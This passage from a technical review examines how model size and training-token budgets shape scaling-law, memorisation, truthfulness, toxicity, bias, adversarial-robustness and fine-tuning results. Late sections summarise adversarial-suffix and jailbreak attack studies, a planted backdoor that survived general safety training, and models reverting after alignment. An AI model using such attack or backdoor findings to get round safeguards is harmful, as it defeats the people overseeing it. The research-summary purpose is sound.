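Rotaru used the full training runs to estimate the compute-optimal frontier. At each of twenty compute budgets, he recorded the loss each available model had reached, fitted a curve through the losses, and took the model size at the curve's lowest point as the best. The best size grew with compute C as C^0.42, more slowly than the C^0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

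This could mean that extra text is more useful in Romanian, but the method may also have lowered the exponent. Most of the checkpoints come from before the learning rate decays, and Rotaru notes that he hasn't measured the resulting bias. His largest budget, 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, falls near the end of the 1.5B model's run, when its learning rate has dropped but the larger models' rates have not, which gives the smaller model an advantage. The estimates at the largest budgets fall below the fitted line, but either this bias or a real change in the exponent would have that effect.

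Gemstones gives a further reason for caution. With one fitting method, McLeish and colleagues got an exponent of 0.46 from all their checkpoints, 0.50 from those up to 100 billion tokens and 0.80 from those above 120 billion. When they refitted the data recovered from Hoffmann's graph using only five model sizes, that exponent rose from 0.51 to 0.61. These choices can easily produce a difference of 0.08 between two suites.

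### Hubble and memorisation

To study memorisation, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. They trained each of the four combinations of model size and data twice, once on the web text alone and once with book passages, biographies and test questions added. They randomly chose how often each item appeared, from never to 256 times. This lets researchers compare memorised items with similar ones that the model never saw, which is impossible with documents that happened to be in the corpus.

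At the same number of copies, the 8B model memorised more than the 1B model on every test. With five times as much training text, models memorised less on nearly all of the tests. Because size and data have opposite effects, memorisation of such items should rise with size in a fixed-token suite, but could rise slowly, stay level or fall in a fixed-ratio suite.

The data effect applies only when the number of copies stays the same. The added items made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger one. If a password appears on more pages as a developer collects more of the web, its share of the corpus won't necessarily fall.

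Forgetting may explain part of the effect, because the copies are five times further apart in the larger corpus. In a separate experiment on 1B models, Wei and colleagues added the items during only one quarter of training. Models given the items in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while models given them in the last quarter memorised more than usual. But Biderman and colleagues found that training order hardly mattered in Pythia's 12B model. The two teams used different model sizes and measures of memorisation, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

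### Calculating the effects from a two-by-two table

Hubble's benchmark scores show how to calculate the effects of scale from four models. The Core score is an average over a broad set of tasks, and random guessing would score 25 per cent on the MMLU exam questions.

| Model | Core, 100 billion tokens | Core, 500 billion tokens | MMLU, 100 billion tokens | MMLU, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
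| 1B | 27.8 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 25.7 |
| 8B | 40.8 | 50.0 | 28.0 | 53.9 |

Subtracting one cell from another gives each effect in points:

| Effect | Calculation | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, at 100 billion tokens | 8B/100 − 1B/100 | 13.0 | 3.1 |
| Size, at 500 billion tokens | 8B/500 − 1B/500 | 15.8 | 28.2 |
| Data, at 1B | 1B/500 − 1B/100 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Data, at 8B | 8B/500 − 8B/100 | 9.2 | 25.9 |
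| Joint | 8B/500 − 1B/100 | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Trade-off | 8B/100 − 1B/500 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Interaction | Size effect at 500 − size effect at 100 | 2.8 | 25.1 |

The joint and trade-off rows are approximate because model size grows eightfold and text only fivefold. Judging by the sizes in their names, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens took 60 per cent more compute than the 1B model trained on 500 billion. Calculating the effects per doubling corrects for this. Size doubles 3 times and text 2.32 times, so the average effect on Core is 14.4 / 3 = 4.8 points per doubling of size and 7.8 / 2.32 = 3.4 points per doubling of text. The joint effect of doubling both is then 8.2 points, and the trade-off at equal compute, from doubling size and halving text, is 1.4 points in favour of the larger model.

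A team designing its own experiment can avoid the conversion by multiplying model size and training tokens by the same factor, as with the 1B and 2B Gemstones models at 22 and 44 billion tokens. The 1B model at 22 billion tokens and the 2B model at 44 billion have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, while the 1B model at 44 billion and the 2B model at 22 billion use equal compute.

Averages would be misleading for MMLU, where the interaction between size and data is almost as large as their joint effect. The 1B model scores close to chance with either amount of text, and the 8B model does little better with 100 billion tokens. A fixed-token suite would therefore show that size has little effect on these exam questions at 100 billion tokens but a very large effect at 500 billion.

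### How many seeds a small effect needs

Each of these cells comes from a single training run. Let s be the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed, and n the number of runs per cell. A true effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The table shows the n needed to reach that chance when the true effect is 2 points.

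| Quantity | Standard error | Seeds per cell if s = 1 point | Seeds per cell if s = 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or data effect, averaged over the table | s/√n | 2 | 8 |
| Difference between two cells | s × √(2/n) | 4 | 16 |
| Interaction | 2s/√n | 8 | 32 |

The variation between seeds that Magnusson and colleagues found makes the last column realistic for a single benchmark. Detecting a 2-point interaction there would take 128 training runs. An effect twice as large needs a quarter as many. (With very few runs the true requirement is somewhat higher, because researchers also have to estimate s.)

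If s is 1 point on Core, the 2.8-point interaction in Hubble has a standard error of 2 and could easily be due to chance. The average size effect of 14.4 points has a standard error of 1 and is clearly not due to chance, and neither is the 25-point interaction on MMLU.

Decay branches reduce the compute needed for the data comparison but don't remove the need for multiple seeds. Branches from one run share their starting parameters and most of their training, so ten of them still count as one run when estimating how much results vary by chance. Extra seeds don't reduce the sampling error of a small test such as CrowS-Pairs.

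## Truthfulness, toxicity, attack robustness and fine-tuning under different token budgets

Few published claims about safety and scale come from experiments that vary model size and training tokens independently. Most rest on the finished models of one family, or on two models trained with about the same compute. The conclusions they support about scale therefore depend on how the developers set their token budgets.

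### Do larger models repeat more misconceptions?

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) found in *TruthfulQA* that the largest language models were generally the least truthful. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, on topics such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

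The best model, GPT-3 175B with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a human participant. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than a much smaller one. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the 6B model did 12 per cent worse than the 125M model.

Lin and colleagues attribute the trend to "imitative falsehoods", false answers that the training text makes likely. A larger model predicts its training text better, so it should repeat the misconceptions in that text more often. The team also tested trivia questions with the same sentence structure but no misconception behind them. Larger models did better on those, so awkward wording is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

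Pythia models of every size trained on the same number of tokens, but it isn't safe to assume this of the models within each of these families. GPT-3 175B trained on 300 billion tokens, and if the smaller GPT-3 models did too, their trend shows the effect of size with equal amounts of data. GPT-Neo/J combines models from two separate releases. The study also tested GPT-2 and UnifiedQA, and the UnifiedQA models had extra training on question answering. Pythia therefore provides better evidence of a size effect, and Michaelov and Bergen also found that its larger models did worse on TruthfulQA.

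The scoring exaggerates the decline in the truthfulness of written answers. An answer counts as true if it avoids saying anything false, so "No comment" gets full marks. Only 21 per cent of the best model's answers were both true and informative, so nearly two thirds of its true answers were uninformative. Larger models gave more informative answers, which gave them more chances to be wrong. This can't explain the decline on the multiple-choice version, where models must answer. However, most models scored below chance on that version.

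Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on GPT-3 175B and discarded those it consistently got right, keeping 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. The filtering probably makes the largest GPT-3 model look worse relative to the smaller ones. It is a less convincing explanation for the GPT-Neo/J results, unless those models share GPT-3's particular weaknesses.

Prompts can reverse the trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which reviews reported safety trends, cites earlier work in which accuracy on TruthfulQA rose with model size when the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers. It also notes that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A change in a TruthfulQA score may therefore reflect what a model knows as much as its tendency to repeat falsehoods.

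### Chinchilla and Gopher on TruthfulQA

Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same amount of compute to train, but Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters and trained on nearly five times as much text. Chinchilla did better on TruthfulQA, scoring 43.6 per cent without examples in the prompt, compared with 29.5 per cent for Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues describe the result as in stark contrast to the findings of Lin and colleagues. The two studies agree on model size, since the smaller model was more truthful in both. But the result conflicts with the explanation that better text prediction leads to more imitative falsehoods. Chinchilla predicts text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, so by that explanation it should have scored lower.

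By a rough calculation, Chinchilla's smaller size could account for about 4 points of its 14.1-point gain over Gopher, and its extra text for the other 10. Chinchilla has two fewer doublings of parameters than Gopher and 2.2 more doublings of text, so the gain equals −2a + 2.2b, where a is the effect of doubling the parameters and b is the effect of doubling the text. If the 12 per cent gap in GPT-Neo/J means 12 percentage points, a is about −2 points and b is about 4.5.

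This doesn't fit the Pythia results, where further training lowered TruthfulQA scores, most of all in the larger models. Extra text could have lowered Chinchilla's score too only if each doubling of parameters lowered scores by more than 7 points, over three times the GPT-Neo/J estimate. Extra text may begin to raise scores somewhere between Pythia's scale and Chinchilla's, but two models aren't enough to establish whether or where this happens.

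One reason for a change of sign could be that TruthfulQA becomes a test of knowledge once models are good enough. Chinchilla scored 67.0 per cent on TriviaQA, where misconceptions play little part, against Gopher's 52.8. This gain of 14.2 points is almost the same as the gain on TruthfulQA.

Chinchilla also differs from Gopher in more than its budget:

- Its optimiser was AdamW instead of Adam, which Hoffmann and colleagues found improved both loss and performance on other tasks after fine-tuning.
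- Its tokeniser shares about 94 per cent of its tokens with Gopher's, and the team says the new version particularly helps with mathematics and chemistry.
- It trained on the same collection of text, but with the sources in different proportions.
- Its peak learning rate was 2.5 times as high and its batches were half the size, so it made about nine times as many updates.

The tokeniser seems unlikely to matter much for questions about superstitions. The optimiser and the mix of text could explain part of the gain, but measuring how much would require another training run. A larger training set is also more likely to contain the test questions or articles debunking the same myths. Hoffmann and colleagues raise this problem for their language-modelling tests, and it applies here too.

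Prompting affects scores as much as the token budget does. Ten worked examples in the prompt raise Gopher's score to 43.7 per cent, which matches Chinchilla's score without any, and raise Chinchilla's to 66.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark to be used without examples and suspect that examples make models look more truthful than they would be in real use. Zero-shot scores are therefore the better comparison, although Chinchilla is ahead either way.

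### Toxicity and gender bias in the same pair

The change in token budget that shifted TruthfulQA scores by 14 points barely changed some other behaviours. In the table, toxicity is scored from 0 to 1, and all other scores are percentages.

| Measure | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions, accuracy | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| TruthfulQA, no examples | 29.5 | 43.6 |
| Winogender, accuracy | 71.4 | 78.3 |
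| Mean toxicity of unprompted text | 0.081 | 0.087 |
| 95th percentile of toxicity | 0.230 | 0.238 |

Hoffmann and colleagues measured toxicity by having Chinchilla generate 25,000 passages without a prompt and scoring them with Perspective API, an automatic classifier. Chinchilla's passages scored slightly higher on average than Gopher's. In a sample this large the difference may well be real, but it is too small to matter in practice.

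Hoffmann and colleagues report that an earlier study of the Gopher family found that adding parameters had a negligible effect on the toxicity of unprompted text. If that is so, and exchanging parameters for text at equal compute also changes toxicity very little, then adding training text must have little effect either. Neither comparison could have shown this alone, since the equal-compute result could also come from size and data effects that cancel out.

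The conclusion covers only average toxicity in unprompted text, which is mostly harmless whatever the model. A model could become more likely to continue an abusive prompt, or produce rare but much worse passages, without changing the average or even the 95th percentile. The classifier also has known weaknesses. Within those limits, toxicity doesn't always fall with loss, because Chinchilla has the lower loss but is no less toxic.

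Winogender tests whether a model can identify which person a pronoun refers to in sentences that mention an occupation. Some sentences match gender stereotypes about the occupation, and others, called gotchas, contradict them. Chinchilla was more accurate than Gopher in every group, but this could reflect better reading comprehension rather than less gender bias. The drop in accuracy on gotchas is a more direct measure of stereotyping.

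| Pronoun and model | Fits the stereotype | Gotcha | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, Gopher | 76.7 | 59.2 | 17.5 |
| Male, Chinchilla | 80.0 | 62.5 | 17.5 |
| Female, Gopher | 75.8 | 66.7 | 9.1 |
| Female, Chinchilla | 82.5 | 76.7 | 5.8 |

For male pronouns, the drop is the same in both models. For female pronouns it shrinks by 3.3 points, but this could easily be chance. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/120, which suggests that each group has only 120 sentences, and a single score would then have a standard error of about 4 points. The extra text clearly improved pronoun resolution, but there is little evidence that it reduced reliance on stereotypes.

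Models with lower loss tended to score as more biased on CrowS-Pairs, although the accuracy results alone would suggest that compute-optimal training makes models less biased.

### Are larger models harder to attack?

An adversarial attack changes a model's input to make the model give a wrong or harmful answer it wouldn't otherwise have given. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger models without safety training aren't consistently harder to attack. They fine-tuned ten Pythia models and several Qwen2.5 models as classifiers, for example to detect spam or judge whether a film review is positive. Their attacks added a short string of text, usually found by automated search, to each input. They counted an attack as successful if it made the model misclassify an example it had previously got right.

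On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier, which has 7.6 million parameters without its output vocabulary, and less than 20 per cent of the time against the 12B model. On spam, it succeeded more often against a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no apparent difference. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B, larger ones seemed more robust on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam.

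The Pythia comparison measures the effect of model size when every model is trained on the same amount of data. The smallest model, which started as the 14M Pythia model, had about 21,000 training tokens per parameter, and the largest had 25. If very long training makes small models fragile, overtraining could explain some of the larger models' advantage on film reviews. The comparison would still hold for these models at 300 billion tokens, but a suite with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters might show a weaker trend.

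Qwen2.5 partly tests whether overtraining alone causes fragility. With a training set of 18 trillion tokens, the 0.5B model may have trained on up to 36,000 tokens per parameter and the 14B model on up to about 1,300. If overtraining were the only cause, the small Qwen2.5 models should be at least as fragile as the small Pythia models, but differences between sizes are smaller in Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes and suspect that the enormous training set, much of it generated by larger models, also helps.

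This is evidence against the simplest version of the overtraining explanation, but it isn't conclusive. The smallest Qwen2.5 model is over 60 times the size of the smallest Pythia classifier, which has 7.6 million parameters and may be fragile simply because it is so small. The families also differ in pretraining text, architecture and later training. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune and attack one small Pythia model at several checkpoints. If the extra text causes the fragility, the model's robustness should decline over training.

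Howe and colleagues also attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests, and here robustness rose steadily with size. They attribute this to safety training, which they think larger models learn from more efficiently. That is plausible, but Qwen2.5's developers haven't disclosed enough about the chat training to show that it was the same for every size.

Two studies that Canale reviews make it even harder to generalize about size. One found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training) within model families from 7B to 70B. In the other, larger models needed fewer examples of bad behaviour in the prompt before they copied it.

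### How the token rule changes the cost of attack and defence

Howe and colleagues also used adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a model and then trains it on the attacked examples. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round took more. To compare sizes fairly, the team expressed the compute used for attacks and defences as a share of each model's pretraining compute.

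That share means different things under different token rules. An attack has to run the model many times, and each run takes compute proportional to the parameter count N. Pretraining compute is proportional to N × D. Dividing one by the other cancels N, so the number of attack steps that a given share buys depends on D:

- In a fixed-token suite such as Pythia, the same share buys roughly the same number of steps at every size.
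- In a fixed-ratio suite, it buys ten times as many steps against a model ten times larger.
- A model trained on 18 trillion tokens gives the attacker 60 times as many steps as one of the same size trained on 300 billion.

Plotting robustness against the share of pretraining compute could therefore make larger models look robust in a fixed-token suite and weak in a fixed-ratio one, even if each model could withstand the same number of steps in both. The number of steps, or absolute compute, is a safer axis for comparing suites.

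Canale reanalysed the public Pythia results to find how much adversarial training it takes to bring attack success below 10 per cent. The required compute grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Doubling the parameters therefore takes about 52 per cent more defence compute, but about 24 per cent fewer training rounds if the compute per round is proportional to N.

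Canale says that scaling helps if the effort needed to make a model safe grows more slowly than the developer's budget. If the budget grows as N^β, the exponent for defence compute must be below β. Pretraining compute has a β of 1 in a fixed-token suite and 2 in a fixed-ratio suite, so an exponent of 0.60 is low enough in both. With ten times the parameters, defence compute grows about fourfold, while pretraining compute grows 10-fold in the fixed-token suite and 100-fold in the fixed-ratio suite, so defence takes a shrinking share of the budget.

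If the exponent were less favourable, with defence compute growing as N^1.5, for example, defence's share of the budget would grow with model size in a fixed-token suite but shrink in a fixed-ratio suite. The exponent might also differ between suites, because larger models in a fixed-ratio suite train on more text. The exponent of 0.60 was measured only on models trained on 300 billion tokens, so applying it elsewhere assumes that the extra text has no effect.

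In a second study, on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, Canale measured the compute needed to correct particular faults by fine-tuning. The exponent relating this compute to model size was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky dispositions that a model states in two-choice questions. Correcting false answers therefore took about the same compute at every size, and far fewer examples in the larger models. The larger models' advantage shrank considerably when the target was set relative to each model's starting error, so it may come partly from their making fewer errors to begin with.

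The results for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts, were too uncertain to classify. A backdoor planted in the models was easy to remove if the trainer knew its trigger, but it survived general safety training at four of five sizes. The study is a single-author preprint and uses one training method per fault. Qwen2.5 may be a fixed-token suite. The study estimates how the work of correcting a model grows with size, but not how it would change if the amount of pretraining text grew too.

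### Longer pretraining can leave a model worse after fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report that pretraining a model of the same size on more data can make it worse after fine-tuning. They took checkpoints of a version of OLMo-1B trained on 3 trillion tokens, a trillion more than the first release, and instruction-tuned each in the same way. The base model improved throughout pretraining. But after tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations rated by people, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on the ARC science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint at 1.5 trillion.

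They call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drop is only 2 or 3 per cent. Pythia's 70M model also declined late in training on some tests, but without any fine-tuning. The team chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs, so a badly chosen setting is unlikely to have caused the drop after fine-tuning. They found no such drop in OLMo-7B models up to 3 trillion tokens.

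The proposed mechanism is that parameters become more sensitive to change as pretraining goes on. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and some of those changes damage abilities the model already had. Springer and colleagues tested this on models with 15 to 90 million parameters, trained from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters and found that the longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its error. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

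Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so training on more text still improves the fine-tuned model. Later, the improvements get smaller while the sensitivity keeps rising, and the fine-tuned model starts to get worse. This happens earlier when the parameters are changed more.

A simple case shows the arithmetic. The team analysed a two-layer linear network that learns a series of patterns one at a time, strongest first. Learning the nth pattern, of strength σₙ, removes σₙ² from the loss. It also gives random noise one more thing to damage, which adds 2dγ²σₙ, where d is the width of the network and γ² the variance of the noise. The loss after adding noise therefore changes by:

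(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

Suppose that 2dγ² is 1 and the patterns have strengths of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. Learning them changes the loss after noise by −6, −2, 0 and +0.25. Learning the last pattern lowers the loss before noise but raises it after noise. Real language models aren't linear and fine-tuning isn't random noise, so this example shows how the effect could arise but doesn't predict when it will.

A lower fine-tuning learning rate can reduce the damage, but sometimes the model then learns the new task less well. In the small models, tuning the rate for the new task prevented the decline on some datasets but not on others.

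OLMo-1B started to decline at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,100 tokens per parameter, but it isn't clear how this turning point carries over to other model sizes. If the ratio is what matters, a 7B model would start to decline at about 15 trillion tokens, so its good results at 3 trillion don't rule out a later decline. If larger models are more resilient, a 7B model might never decline within a realistic token budget. The published comparison of the 1B and 7B models is consistent with both possibilities.

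### Token count or learning rate?

Springer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their OLMo-1B result. Their checkpoints come from one training run, so the later ones were trained on more text but also saved at a lower learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate causes much of the drop in performance after fine-tuning.

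The argument relies on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move from their current values. In simple forms of training with a constant learning rate η, sharpness tends to climb to about 2/η and stay near that level, so a lower learning rate lets it climb higher. Nobody has proved that large language models behave this way, because their optimisers are more complicated, but the measurements are consistent with it.

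The best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the parameters and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Sharpness stayed steady while the learning rate was constant, even as the model trained on more text, and rose abruptly once the rate began to fall. At the same point, the model began to lose much more of its general abilities when fine-tuned. Sharpness followed the same pattern in Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model.

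*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models pretrained with a higher peak learning rate, or a shorter decay at the end, kept more of their abilities for a given amount of new learning. In 60-million-parameter models, an optimiser designed to avoid sharp regions also delayed the onset of overtraining.

The learning rate can't fully explain the sensitivity, though. In their small controlled models, Springer and colleagues gave every token budget its own schedule that lowered the rate to zero, and sensitivity still increased with the number of tokens. Rofin and colleagues themselves blame decay "rather than token budget alone", and say that their evidence doesn't strictly prove causation. Most of their experiments used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

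Both probably matter, but the published OLMo-1B checkpoints don't show how much of the decline comes from each. Researchers could find out by running short decay branches at several token counts and fine-tuning the final checkpoint of each branch. The practical advice to fine-tune at a lower learning rate is less uncertain. In all four 1-billion-parameter models that Rofin and colleagues tested, a lower rate preserved more general ability, even among runs that fit the new data equally well.

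### Comparing safety-tuned models of different sizes

Giving all eight Pythia models the same safety training may not isolate the effect of size, even if the large models end up both safer and more capable. The base models were trained on equal amounts of text, so the smallest is by far the most overtrained. If overtraining makes a model more sensitive to further training, the same updates would damage the smallest model's abilities more. A suite with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters could then show a smaller gap between sizes.

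Pythia's larger models also trained at lower learning rates, and according to Rofin and colleagues, a lower rate allows a sharper and more fragile model. This would make the large models more sensitive, while the difference in tokens per parameter makes the small ones more sensitive. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, so the direction of the distortion is unknown. The same doubt applies to the classifiers that Howe and colleagues attacked, because they fine-tuned every size from the same starting learning rate.

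Researchers can limit the problem without training new base models. They can test each model's general abilities before and after safety training. If the small models lose far more ability than the large ones, at least part of the gap after tuning comes from the safety training itself. Researchers can also adjust the fine-tuning rate so that every size fits the safety data about equally well, and add the same relative amount of noise to each base model to see which are fragile to begin with.

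These studies mostly measured general abilities. Whether a sensitive model also loses its safety training more easily is a separate question. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) comes closest to answering it, because it varies model size and the amount of pretraining text separately. It studies elasticity, a model's tendency to return to its earlier behaviour when fine-tuned again after alignment training. Elasticity increased with model size and with the amount of pretraining text, which ranged from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens in one comparison and from 2 to 3 trillion in another. The trend held with a second alignment method.

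Taken at face value, a and b are both positive for elasticity. Larger models would then revert more easily in a fixed-token suite, and the trend would be steeper in a fixed-ratio suite. At equal compute, switching from a Gopher-like budget to a Chinchilla-like one could raise or lower elasticity, because the smaller model would reduce it and the extra text would increase it.

Some of the experiments used film reviews as a stand-in for alignment, but reversing a model's tone about films is very different from removing its refusal to help with a crime. Comparisons between token counts also have the learning-rate problem wherever the models are checkpoints of a single run. Neither of the 2026 studies varies both model size and the amount of training data to measure their effects on a safety behaviour. Rofin and colleagues follow individual models through pretraining, and Canale compares sizes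 within families that have nearly constant token budgets.
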